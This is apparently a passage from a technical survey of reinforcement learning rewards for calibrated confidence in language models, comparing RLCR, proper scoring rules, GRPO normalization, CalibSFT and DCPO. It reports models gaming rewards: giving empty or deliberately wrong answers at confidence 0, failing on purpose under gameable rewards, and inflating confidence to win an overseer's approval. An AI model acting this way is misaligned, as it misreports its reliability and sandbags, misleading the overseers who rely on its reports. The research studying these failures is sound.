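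A diversity bonus doesn't restore calibration either. Hwang and Hwang prove that, for a question considered alone, a bonus that treats all answers alike can't change which answer is most likely, so it can't correct a wrong majority. It does stop the most common answer from taking over completely, and with c = 0.6 that answer kept an average share of 0.56 to 0.67. But a larger c lowered the share, so the developer's choice of bonus partly determines how confident the model appears. Ding's bonus for keeping answers balanced across questions stopped the small Transformer from giving one answer to everything, but the network settled on another arbitrary pattern, and its accuracy fell to chance.

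*Co-rewarding* (2025) changes the source of the votes by comparing answers to a question with answers to a rephrased version. When three Qwen models were trained on the MATH dataset, voting accuracy stayed stable with this method but fell sharply with ordinary majority voting. A mistake that depends on the wording is less likely to be rewarded, but a misconception that appears under both wordings still earns the full reward.

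## Rewarding the answer and the stated confidence together

Unlike a reward for self-agreement, a score that compares stated confidence with an answer key depends on the truth. But the model chooses both its answer and its confidence, so the easiest way for it to forecast accurately is to give an answer it knows is wrong and state low confidence in it.

### A perfect score for a wrong answer

A reward equal to the negative of the Brier penalty gives no credit for the answer itself. A model that has a 70% chance of being right and reports a confidence of 0.7 receives −0.21 on average. If it writes nonsense and reports 0, it receives 0, the highest possible reward.

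Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a Qwen2.5-7B model that had already reached 63.0% accuracy on HotpotQA through correctness-only RL. The model learned to write empty or trivial answers with a stated confidence of 0. Its accuracy fell to zero, while its ECE and Brier score reached a perfect 0.00. This is an extreme case of confidence reward hacking, and calibration measures alone would not reveal it.

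One remedy is to apply the Brier reward only to the text after the answer, where the model discusses its uncertainty and states its confidence. Damani and colleagues also tried this. Accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08. However, AUROC was only 0.53, and the Brier score of 0.24 was no better than if the model had given its overall accuracy as its confidence every time.

### RLCR's reward and theorem

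RLCR instead pays for the answer as well:

reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²

Here q is the stated confidence. Averaged over many questions, the reward is simply accuracy minus the Brier score.

Damani and colleagues prove two things about it. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, the answer's chance of being right. Among answers with honest confidence, the expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be right. Both results follow from writing out the expected reward. The outcome contributes p, and the expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so

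expected reward = p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q = p, so a model that states its confidence honestly earns p², which rises with p. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0, so an honest attempt with any chance of success earns more.

Replacing p with p² makes the reward for an improvement depend on how likely the model already was to succeed. Under correctness-only RL, raising the chance of success from 0.05 to 0.10 adds 0.05 to the expected reward, the same as raising it from 0.85 to 0.90. Under RLCR, the first improvement adds 0.0075 and the second adds 0.0875. The incentive to make progress on very hard questions is therefore weak, although a higher chance of success always increases the expected reward.

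The second half of the theorem compares honest reports, but few models report their confidence honestly when training starts. The expected reward can also be written as q(2p − q), which is negative whenever the stated confidence is more than twice the true chance. A model that states 0.9 for answers that are right 40% of the time gets an average reward of −0.09. Giving up and stating 0 would raise the average to 0, while stating 0.4 for the same answers would raise it to 0.16. The theorem identifies the best policy, but not which improvement training will find first.

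### Results on HotpotQA

Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight passages. A third of the questions came with both of the passages needed to answer them, a third with one and a third with neither, so the model could only guess at many of the answers. They tested on 1,000 held-out questions, all with both needed passages. The table gives results for stated confidence.

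| Model | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 0.397 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness only | 0.630 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 0.621 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | Correctness only | 0.617 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | RLCR | 0.613 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-8B | Correctness only | 0.627 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
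| Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 0.618 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.58 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.03. Accuracy was 0.9 percentage points lower than with correctness-only RL, which is within the sampling error for 1,000 questions (about 1.5 points for each model). The model used the whole confidence scale, with many reports between 0.4 and 0.8, and its accuracy rose with its confidence, so the low ECE did not come from reporting one number for everything.

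The gain in discrimination is smaller than the gain in calibration. A model that is right 62.1% of the time and always reports 0.621 has a Brier score of 0.235, not far above RLCR's 0.21. Of the other two models, OLMo-2 has a Brier score of 0.24, about what a constant report would achieve, and Qwen3-8B's 0.28 is worse. RLCR removed much of the overconfidence in both but added little to help a user decide which answers to check.

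Under the RLCR prompt, the model also analyzes its uncertainty before stating a number, which might by itself explain the improvement. Tests by Damani and colleagues show that most of the benefit came from the reward. When they told the RLCR-trained Qwen2.5-7B to skip the analysis, its ECE rose only to 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. When they told the correctness-only model to write the analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

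A second model can do nearly as well on familiar questions. Damani and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen2.5-7B to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. Its predictions had an ECE of 0.07, a Brier score of 0.22 and an AUROC of 0.66. The drawback is having to train and run two models.

RLCR also improved Qwen2.5-7B's calibration on mathematics. After training on Big-Math, a large collection of problems, the model had an ECE of 0.10 on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 0.26 for correctness-only RL. Accuracy was almost the same, at 0.727 with RLCR and 0.729 with correctness-only RL.

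### How much weight calibration can carry

A developer who cares more about calibration might multiply the squared error by some number k. An honest attempt then earns

p − k × p(1 − p) = p(1 − k(1 − p))

With p = 0.3, this is 0.09 for k = 1 but −0.12 for k = 2. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 still earns 0, so giving up is the better choice when k = 2. In general, an honest attempt is better than giving up only if p is above 1 − 1/k, which is 0.5 for k = 2 and 0.75 for k = 4.

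The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt under four rewards. In every column, a deliberate error at confidence 0 earns 0.

| Chance of being right | Brier alone | RLCR (k = 1) | k = 2 | Outcome plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
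| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

For k = 2, the expected reward is lowest at p = 0.25. Below that, a model increases its reward by getting worse. Between 0.25 and 0.5, small improvements increase the reward, but dropping to p = 0 increases it more.

The last column replaces the Brier penalty with the log penalty. An honest attempt is then worth making only above a 65% chance of success. Paying more for right answers lowers this threshold but can't remove it. If a right answer earns λ points, an honest model's expected reward rises with p as long as

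λ ≥ (penalty for a right answer) − (penalty for a wrong answer)

with both penalties taken at a stated confidence of p. For the Brier score, the right-hand side is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so one point is enough. For the log score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0. However large λ is, there are questions hard enough to make failing on purpose more profitable. Damani and colleagues' theorem therefore extends to other bounded proper scores, with a large enough λ, but not to the log score.

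They tested the prediction on an artificial task. Qwen2.5-7B saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. Trained with RLCR, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly, with an ECE of 0.02. Trained with the log version, it almost always answered "−1", which is not one of the options, with confidence 0. The prompt had mentioned this response as a way to abstain, so the model didn't have to discover it by itself.

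On HotpotQA, the log version did not collapse, despite the incentive to fail. Accuracy was 59.5% and ECE was 0.07, both slightly worse than with RLCR.

### Conditions for a reward that resists gaming

Tan and colleagues generalize the theorem to rewards in which the payment for a right answer can itself depend on confidence. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer at confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. They require three properties:

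- Higher confidence earns more on right answers and less on wrong ones.
- The honest report has the highest expected reward.
- An honest model's expected reward rises with its chance of being right.

Proper scoring rules used alone lack the third property, so a model can raise its score by lowering its own success rate. For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right can write gibberish half the time, which lowers that chance to 30%, and then accurately report a confidence of 0.3.

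Tan and colleagues prove that a smooth reward has these properties, in a weak form that allows ties, exactly when three conditions hold:

q × f′(q) + (1 − q) × g′(q) = 0

f′(q) ≥ 0

f(0) ≥ g(0)

Under the first condition, a small change from an honest report gains as much when the answer is right as it loses when the answer is wrong, after weighting each by its probability. Under the second, the reward for a right answer never falls as confidence rises. Together they imply that the reward for a wrong answer never increases as confidence rises.

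The third condition prevents the gaming. An honest model's expected reward has slope f(p) − g(p). Since f never falls and g never rises, if a right answer is rewarded at least as much as a wrong one at confidence 0, the same holds at every confidence. A developer with a proper reward therefore only needs to compare the two rewards at confidence 0. RLCR just meets the condition, because both rewards are 0. With k = 2, the condition fails, because a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. The log version also fails, because the reward for a right answer goes to minus infinity as confidence approaches 0.

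Correctness-only RL passes too, but only with ties, so resistance to gaming is compatible with severe overconfidence.

### Rewards built from abstention thresholds

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above t. This suggests another way to build such rewards. However, a single threshold provides a weak training signal, because the reward depends only on whether the model's confidence is above or below it. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which makes the threshold 0.5. When they then asked the model to state its confidence as a number and told it not to abstain, its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.31 and an AUROC of 0.61.

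Averaging over many thresholds solves this. Suppose the model states a confidence q, and the grader then draws a threshold t at random. If t is above q, the grader treats the response as an abstention, worth 0. If t is below q, the answer counts, and on average it earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive when t is below p and negative when t is above it. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by stating q = p, which makes its answer count at every threshold below p and at none above. Raising p increases the expected reward at every threshold where the answer counts, so the model also has an incentive to answer correctly.

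The grader doesn't have to draw a threshold, because the average reward has a simple formula. If all thresholds are equally likely, a right answer earns q and a wrong one earns q + ln(1 − q). If threshold t instead has weight 2(1 − t), so that lenient thresholds count more, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². These are exactly RLCR's rewards, so RLCR can be understood as an average over many exams with different penalties for guessing.

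Tan and colleagues credit the averaging method to Jiayun Wu and colleagues and to Sean Wu and colleagues. Tan and colleagues prove that any reward that meets their weak conditions is an average of this kind, plus a fixed amount for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong ones.

The weights affect whether overconfidence or underconfidence is penalized more. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Under RLCR, reporting 0.9 or 0.5 instead of 0.7 lowers the expected reward by 0.04. With equal weights, reporting 0.9 lowers it by 0.13 and reporting 0.5 lowers it by 0.05, so a model that is unsure of its chances does better to report a lower number. Tan and colleagues constructed a series of rewards between correctness-only RL and the equal-weight average. In their experiments, models trained nearer the equal-weight end were generally less overconfident. The exception was Qwen3-4B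 on DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, where many responses were in an invalid format.

### Gameable and safe rewards in training

Tan and colleagues' main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. One of their four question sets, HotpotQA-Modified, omits two random passages from each question, so some questions lack the evidence needed to answer them. The table gives accuracy after training. "Gameable" means the reward fails the conditions above.

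| Reward | Gameable | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 0.627 | 0.210 | 0.323 | 0.419 |
| RLCR | No | 0.632 | 0.203 | 0.312 | 0.398 |
| Equal-weight thresholds | No | 0.611 | 0.192 | 0.317 | 0.292 |
| RLCR with k = 2 | Yes | 0.530 | 0.096 | 0.319 | 0.000 |
| Outcome plus log score | Yes | 0.202 | 0.020 | 0.275 | 0.000 |
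| Outcome plus 0.19 × log score | Barely | 0.627 | 0.209 | 0.314 | 0.426 |
| Brier or log score alone | Yes | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

With k = 2 on HotpotQA-Modified, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. We would expect this from the incentive, since hard questions are more often below the 50% threshold. In some responses the model wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

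Some of these refusals may be desirable. If the passages don't contain the answer, "Unknown" is more useful than a guess, and k = 2 favors abstaining when the model's chance of being right is below 50%. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't establish when abstaining is desirable. But on DeepMath, the same reward produced a model that gave almost no right answers, even to easy problems that a model trained with correctness-only RL solved 53% of the time.

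The gameable reward, k = 2, did no visible harm on BigMath. Accuracy on hard problems was 0.319, compared with 0.323 under correctness-only RL, although most of these problems were presumably below the threshold. The reward also did little harm on the original HotpotQA, where accuracy was 0.651, compared with 0.657. Tan and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. Perhaps the model can't distinguish easy questions from hard ones and treats them all as average. That would fit the results, because average accuracy under correctness-only RL was above 50% on the original HotpotQA and, if the difficulty groups are of similar size, on BigMath, but below 50% on the two datasets where k = 2 did damage. Four datasets are too few to confirm this.

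The "barely" gameable reward works because it puts a small weight on the log score. It gives the model an incentive to fail only when an answer has less than a 1 in 203 chance of being right, and the lowest confidence the model could report was 1 in 202. Limiting the range of confidence the model can report makes an unbounded score usable.

Model size may also matter. The full-weight log version cut the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on easy HotpotQA-Modified questions from 0.627 to 0.202, whereas Damani and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model had no such drop with a similar reward and similar data. The prompts and training settings also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

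The equal-weight average meets all of Tan and colleagues' conditions for a safe reward, yet on DeepMath it lowered accuracy from 0.531 to 0.331 on easy problems and from 0.419 to 0.292 on hard ones. This is probably because it punishes confident errors very heavily and models start out overconfident. A model that states 0.95 and is right half the time earns about −0.55 on average under this reward, compared with 0.05 under RLCR. It could easily earn much more by giving up and stating confidence 0, even though honest effort would eventually earn more still. The conditions rule out rewards whose best policy is to fail, but they don't guarantee that training reaches the best policy.

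### A bonus for sounding sure

Adding 0.2 × q to a Brier reward moves the best report from p to p + 0.1. The same happens under RLCR, where the slope of the expected reward becomes −2(q − p) + 0.2, which is zero at q = p + 0.1. The left-hand side of Tan and colleagues' first condition becomes 0.2 instead of 0.

This bonus harms calibration without encouraging deliberate errors. For p up to 0.9, the highest expected reward under RLCR plus the bonus is p² + 0.2p + 0.01, which still rises with p. Answers that are more likely to be right also still get higher reports, except that every answer with at least a 90% chance of being right gets a report of 1. Anyone who knows the size of the bonus can recover the other answers' true probabilities by subtracting 0.1 from their reports.

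A threshold does more damage. Suppose the model gets the extra 0.2 only when it reports at least 0.7, perhaps because a supervisor then lets it act without approval. If an answer's chance of being correct is p, exaggerating to 0.7 lowers the expected score by (0.7 − p)² before the extra 0.2 is added. The model therefore gains by exaggerating whenever p is above 0.7 − √0.2, or about 0.25. Every answer with a chance between 0.25 and 0.7 then gets the same report of 0.7, so subtracting a constant can't recover the differences between them.

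### The credibility trilemma

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, argue that this conflict is unavoidable when a system's freedom to act depends on its own reports. In their model, an agent chooses an action and reports a confidence q, and an overseer approves the action with probability a(q). The agent's expected payoff, apart from a part it can't affect through its report, is

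−(q − p)² + B × a(q)

where B is the value of approval relative to calibration. Their theorem says that no agent can always choose the most useful action, always report its true chance of success and always get approval, if for some tasks the most useful action has too low a chance of success. "Too low" means below the lowest report at which approval is at least as likely as refusal.

On such a task, being useful requires the agent to take a particular action, and being honest requires it to report a particular value below that level, so the overseer refuses at least half the time. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's incentives. In effect, it shows that an overseer who screens out low reports will sometimes refuse an honest agent, which is the purpose of screening.

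The theorem also needs a stricter definition of calibration than the usual one. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 90% chance of success and half have 60%, and the overseer approves reports of at least 0.7. An agent that reports 0.75 every time is calibrated in the ordinary sense, chooses the most useful action and always gets approval. Lovén and colleagues recognize this and require each report to match the chance of success on that particular task. A developer who checks only ECE would therefore find no trilemma here, even though the constant report contains no information about individual tasks.

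The incentives come in through a separate result, which estimates how far the best report moves when approval changes smoothly with confidence:

best report ≈ p + (B/2) × (slope of a at p)

The bonus of 0.2 × q fits this formula if B is 0.2 and the overseer approves with probability q. The slope is then 1, and the formula gives p + 0.1, as before. A proposition in the paper's appendix covers every smooth payoff that varies with the report, including a straight line like this one. The abstract seems to exclude this example, because it attributes the loss of honesty to "non-affine" incentives, meaning those that don't follow a straight line.

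The theorem applies to the example only if some tasks have less than a 50% chance of success, since that is where approval becomes as likely as refusal. If every task is easier than that, the theorem rules nothing out, but the agent still overstates its confidence by 0.1, so inflation is the more general problem. Overstating its confidence also doesn't give the agent full autonomy here. It can still be refused, because approval is certain only at a report of 1, and for most tasks the bonus is too small to make that report worthwhile.

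An overseer who expects exaggeration can sometimes allow for it. Lovén and colleagues show that to approve exactly the tasks whose chance of success is at least m, the overseer should set the threshold at m + √B. With B = 0.2 and m = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.95. Agents with a chance between 0.5 and 0.95 all report 0.95 and get approval, while those below 0.5 would lose too much by exaggerating that far. The reports are badly calibrated, but the overseer still approves the right tasks. With m = 0.7, no threshold works, because it would have to be about 1.15 and reports can't exceed 1.

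Lovén and colleagues also ran an experiment that involved no training. They sampled up to 32 responses per task from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 100 arithmetic, factual and coding tasks. A program then used the known answers to select the response with the best combination of Brier score and approval bonus. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities because the model's stated confidence was almost always 1. Without a bonus, choosing among 32 responses lowered the Brier score by 0.277. The largest bonus raised the score by 0.113 compared with no bonus. With the threshold at 0.7, about 66% of the selected responses to difficult tasks had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, up from 19% without selection. Two other models gave similar results.

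The program maximized the same payoff that the theory uses, so these results mostly confirm the arithmetic. They don't show whether a model would learn to exaggerate during training, as the paper acknowledges. A sharp threshold could slow that learning. With a threshold of 0.7, moving from an honest 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the payoff by 0.01 because 0.6 is still below the threshold. A model that changes its reports in small steps may therefore never reach 0.7, where the payoff would be higher than at 0.5.

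RLCR by itself is outside the trilemma because it doesn't reward approval. The conflict begins when a developer adds such a reward, or when raters who like confident answers introduce one. Lovén and colleagues suggest having a separate model report the confidence and training it only on the accuracy of its forecasts. Damani and colleagues included a model of this kind, a second Qwen2.5-7B, in their comparison, and it came close to RLCR on HotpotQA. Its training doesn't reward exaggeration, but its honest reports on difficult tasks will still be low, and someone else will have to do those tasks or leave them undone.

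## How the training algorithm can lose calibration under a proper reward

Training may not produce honest confidence even when honest confidence earns the highest expected reward. The algorithm estimates the expected reward from a handful of sampled responses per question, and it often rescales their rewards. Both steps can leave a model overconfident, even under a strictly proper scoring rule.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

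GRPO turns the rewards in each group into advantages, numbers that set how strongly the update makes each response more or less likely:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ (group standard deviation + ε)

The constant ε is tiny and only prevents division by zero. Dividing by the standard deviation can ruin calibration, but subtracting the mean does no harm. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) prove in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that without the division, the expected advantage is proportional to the true one.

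In two experiments, models learned to predict the probability of a yes-or-no event, with the log score as the reward. The first used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own random chance of "yes". The model was a table that learned which of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, to report for each category. In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. The rewards came from real experiments, and the test used genes whose suppression was not in the training data. ECE here compares the stated probability with how often the event happened, since the model is not judging its own answer.

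| Algorithm | Artificial data, ECE | AUROC | Gene experiment, ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

RLOO compares each reward with the other samples' mean reward, and PPO compares it with a learned prediction. Neither divides by the group's standard deviation.

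On the artificial data, ordinary GRPO learned to report 0.99 for every category with a chance above one half and 0.01 for every other category. All four algorithms were almost equally good at predicting which outcome was more likely, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the miscalibration. The gene experiment may somewhat overstate GRPO's miscalibration, because Bereket and Leskovec evaluated the version of each other algorithm with the best validation reward, but evaluated GRPO at the same late step even though its validation reward had started falling early.

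A group of two reports is enough to show the cause. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model reports 0.7 in one sample and 0.9 in the other.

| Outcome | Chance | Log score of 0.7 | Log score of 0.9 | Advantage of 0.9, no division | Advantage of 0.9, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.7 | −0.36 | −0.11 | +0.13 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen | 0.3 | −1.20 | −2.30 | −0.55 | −1 |
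| **Expected value** | | −0.61 | −0.76 | −0.08 | +0.4 |

The log score discourages overconfidence by making the rare loss much larger than the common gain. In a group of two, the standard deviation is half the difference between the rewards, so dividing by it turns every gain into +1 and every loss into −1. The higher report then has the better expected advantage whenever the event is more likely than not.

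Something similar happens in larger groups once the reports are close together. Suppose they cluster around q with a small spread s. The log scores then have a standard deviation of about s/q if the event happens and s/(1 − q) if it doesn't. Dividing by these cancels the differences in steepness that made the score proper, and the expected advantage rises with the report at a rate of

(2p − 1) ÷ s

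where p is the true probability. This has the same sign for every q, as under absolute error, so the reports head for 0 or 1. The same cancellation occurs with the Brier score. Bereket and Leskovec trained models only on the log score, but when they estimated the advantages for the Brier score they found a similar bias. It is small while the reports are spread evenly over the whole scale and grows as they become concentrated and overconfident, so the process feeds itself.

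In RLCR, unlike in this setting, each sampled response has its own answer, which may be right or wrong. The result is the same for groups of two. If both answers are right, the more confident response gets the positive advantage, and if both are wrong, the less confident one does. If only one is right, it gets the positive advantage whatever confidence the two responses report. When each answer has a 70% chance of being right, the report of 0.9 has an expected advantage of 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.4, as before. In larger groups that mix right and wrong answers, the standard deviation comes mostly from the reward gap between right and wrong answers, and both kinds are divided by the same number, so the distortion should be weaker. Wang and colleagues used the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation, and RLCR still cut the ECE of Qwen3-8B's stated confidence from 0.34 to 0.14 on eight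 mathematics benchmarks.

Their training also discarded every group whose answers were all right or all wrong, a common way to save computation. This removes the groups in which the division does most harm, but it introduces another bias, toward less extreme confidence. If the model gets a question right 95% of the time, about two thirds of its groups of eight are entirely right and are discarded. Only 85% of the answers in the remaining groups are right, so reporting 0.85 earns the best expected score. For a question with a 5% success rate, reporting 0.15 does. One of their results is consistent with this bias. On GSM8K, RLCR had an accuracy of 0.949 and an ECE of 0.056. Overconfidence alone can't produce an ECE larger than the share of wrong answers, which was 0.051, so the model must have been underconfident on some of its answers.

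### Confidence values the model rarely samples

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence reports that the model makes. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses to each DeepScaleR training question from three untrained models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B). Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5. The reports clustered at a few high values even when the answers were wrong.

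This slows learning because a report's update, like a whole response's, is its probability times the gap between its expected reward and the average reward. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model reports 0.95 in 98% of samples and 0.4 in the other 2%. Under the Brier score, the update toward 0.4 is 0.006. If the model used the two reports equally often, the update would be 0.076, about 13 times as large. Sampling slows learning further, since 85% of groups of eight samples would contain no report of 0.4. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that if one report has probability 1 − ε, the updates to all the reports add up to at most 2ε. A model can still learn the better report, because each small gain in that report's probability makes the next one larger, but their training runs lasted only 160 updates.

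The concentration persisted throughout training. With RLCR and two similar methods, eight responses to the same question contained on average fewer than 5.3 distinct confidence values. ECE fell from about 0.25 to 0.08–0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68.

RLCR looks better on the benchmarks than in its training curves. Its average AUROC on the eight mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.72 before training to 0.82, so the model did learn something about which answers to doubt. The training curves may look worse because training kept only questions with both right and wrong answers, which would leave out the very easy and very hard questions that are simplest to tell apart.

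Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each training question and replace the confidence in each response with

0.5 × share of the 50 that were right + 0.5 × outcome of this response

For a question the model solves 30% of the time, right responses get a confidence target of 0.65 and wrong ones get 0.15. These targets average 0.3, the model's success rate, but they also train it to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Because 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, the researchers sampled equal numbers of responses for each of 100 target values, 34,900 in all. They trained the model on the confidence numbers from every response but on the reasoning only from right ones, so that it wouldn't copy mistakes.

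The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B's stated confidence on the eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.593 | 0.344 | 0.332 | 0.719 |
| Correctness only | 0.642 | 0.315 | 0.311 | 0.732 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.585 | 0.142 | 0.173 | 0.799 |
| RLCR | 0.653 | 0.145 | 0.144 | 0.824 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.672 | 0.086 | 0.128 | 0.863 |

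CalibSFT also lowered ECE and raised AUROC when used before each of four other confidence-training methods, and the gains extended to questions outside mathematics. With RLCR, the share of answers with the most common confidence value fell from 33% to 13%.

The supervised stage alone doesn't calibrate the model well. On GSM8K it raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.31. The model got 95% of the answers right, so an error this large means it had become severely underconfident on easy problems, probably because it was trained on equal numbers of high and low targets. RLCR then brought ECE back down to 0.03.

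The results are consistent with the exploration argument, but CalibSFT gives reinforcement learning both a wider range of confidence reports to work with and a better-calibrated starting model. The comparisons in the table can't separate the two effects.

### Do accuracy and calibration pull in opposite directions?

Ma and colleagues attribute the problem to a more basic conflict between accuracy and calibration. They argue that for an overconfident model, the update that most improves accuracy points against the one that most improves calibration, so combining both goals in one reward means sacrificing one of them.

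Their argument concerns a single question. The model's confidence is the average confidence of its possible responses, and its calibration loss depends on the difference between that average and its accuracy. They assume that average confidence is higher than accuracy, and that right responses tend to carry more confidence than wrong ones. Making right responses more common therefore raises average confidence, which is already too high. They measure how well the two updates agree with a kind of inner product, where a negative value means conflict, and obtain

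agreement = −(slope of the loss as confidence rises) × covariance of correctness and confidence

Both factors after the minus sign are positive, so the result is negative.

But the proof treats accuracy as fixed when it calculates the calibration update, even though the other update changes accuracy. It cites an "Assumption 3" that the paper doesn't list. Suppose half of a model's responses are right with 0.95 confidence, and half are wrong with 0.85 confidence. Average confidence is 0.90 and accuracy is 0.50, so the gap is 0.40. If training raises accuracy to 0.60 by making right responses more common, average confidence rises to 0.91 and the gap shrinks to 0.31. The gap would seem to widen to 0.41 only if we compared the new confidence with the old accuracy.

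For a squared gap, the full calculation gives

agreement = 2 × (confidence − accuracy) × (variance of correctness − covariance of correctness and confidence)

The covariance can't exceed the variance because confidence lies between 0 and 1, so the two updates never conflict in an overconfident model under this loss. In the example, agreement is +0.18, while Ma and colleagues' formula gives −0.02.

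RLCR scores each response separately, so its calibration term behaves a little differently, but it doesn't oppose accuracy in this example either. A right response at 0.95 confidence loses 0.0025 points and a wrong one at 0.85 loses 0.72, so the term favors right responses. When confidence is low, the term favors wrong responses. At 0.3, a right answer loses 0.49 and a wrong one only 0.09, although the extra point for a right answer outweighs the difference. If RLCR does sacrifice accuracy, it is therefore more likely to do so on hard questions than on overconfident answers.

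### Separate rewards for answer and confidence

The remedy that Ma and colleagues propose could still be useful without the theorem. Their method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), asks the model to write its confidence after its answer and rewards the two parts separately. The tokens of the reasoning and answer get credit only for correctness. The confidence tokens get a reward of

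−|confidence − target|

where the target is half the response's own outcome and half the share of right answers in its group.

Qwen3-8B trained this way on DeepScaleR had an accuracy of 0.608 and an ECE of 0.128 for stated confidence on five mathematics benchmarks. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation, accuracy fell to 0.573 and ECE rose to 0.258. Misplaced credit is a simpler explanation than conflicting goals. Under a combined reward, a badly chosen confidence number lowers the advantage of every token in the response, including hundreds of tokens of sound reasoning, which adds noise to what the model learns about solving problems.

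The best report under this absolute-error reward is the median of the target, so averaging outcomes over a group reduces the incentive to report confidence near 0 or 1. Only half of DCPO's target is a group average. The table shows the best report for groups of eight, assuming the model can't tell its right answers to a question from its wrong ones.

| Chance of being right | Target is own outcome | Half own outcome, half group share | Target is group share |
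|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

With squared error, the best report in every column would equal the chance of being right. Under DCPO's target, the best report overstates a 70% chance by 0.11, and it jumps from 0.31 to 0.69 as the chance rises from 0.45 to 0.55. The mixture therefore reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it.

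In practice, the targets ranked differently. Using only the group share gave an ECE of 0.209, compared with 0.138 for the response's own outcome and 0.128 for the mixture. The group share did worst on the hardest problems, with an ECE of 0.433 on AIME 2025, compared with 0.141 for the response's own outcome. Perhaps the model could often detect whether an attempt had failed, in which case reports near 0 and 1 are nearly honest. A target that is the same for the whole group does not reward the model for using that information.

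### Does RLCR cost accuracy?

The published comparisons differ on whether RLCR raises or lowers accuracy, and by how much. The Qwen3-14B and three-test code averages below are calculated from Ma and colleagues' separate scores.

| Source | Model | Tests | Correctness-only RL | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.630 | 0.621 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 5 mathematics | 0.604 or 0.574 | 0.565 |
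| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 5 mathematics | 0.643 | 0.598 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 3 code | 0.514 | 0.482 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 7 mathematics | 0.706 | 0.682 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 7 mathematics | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 7 mathematics | 0.460 | 0.494 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 4 code | 0.581 | 0.553 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 8 mathematics | 0.642 | 0.653 |

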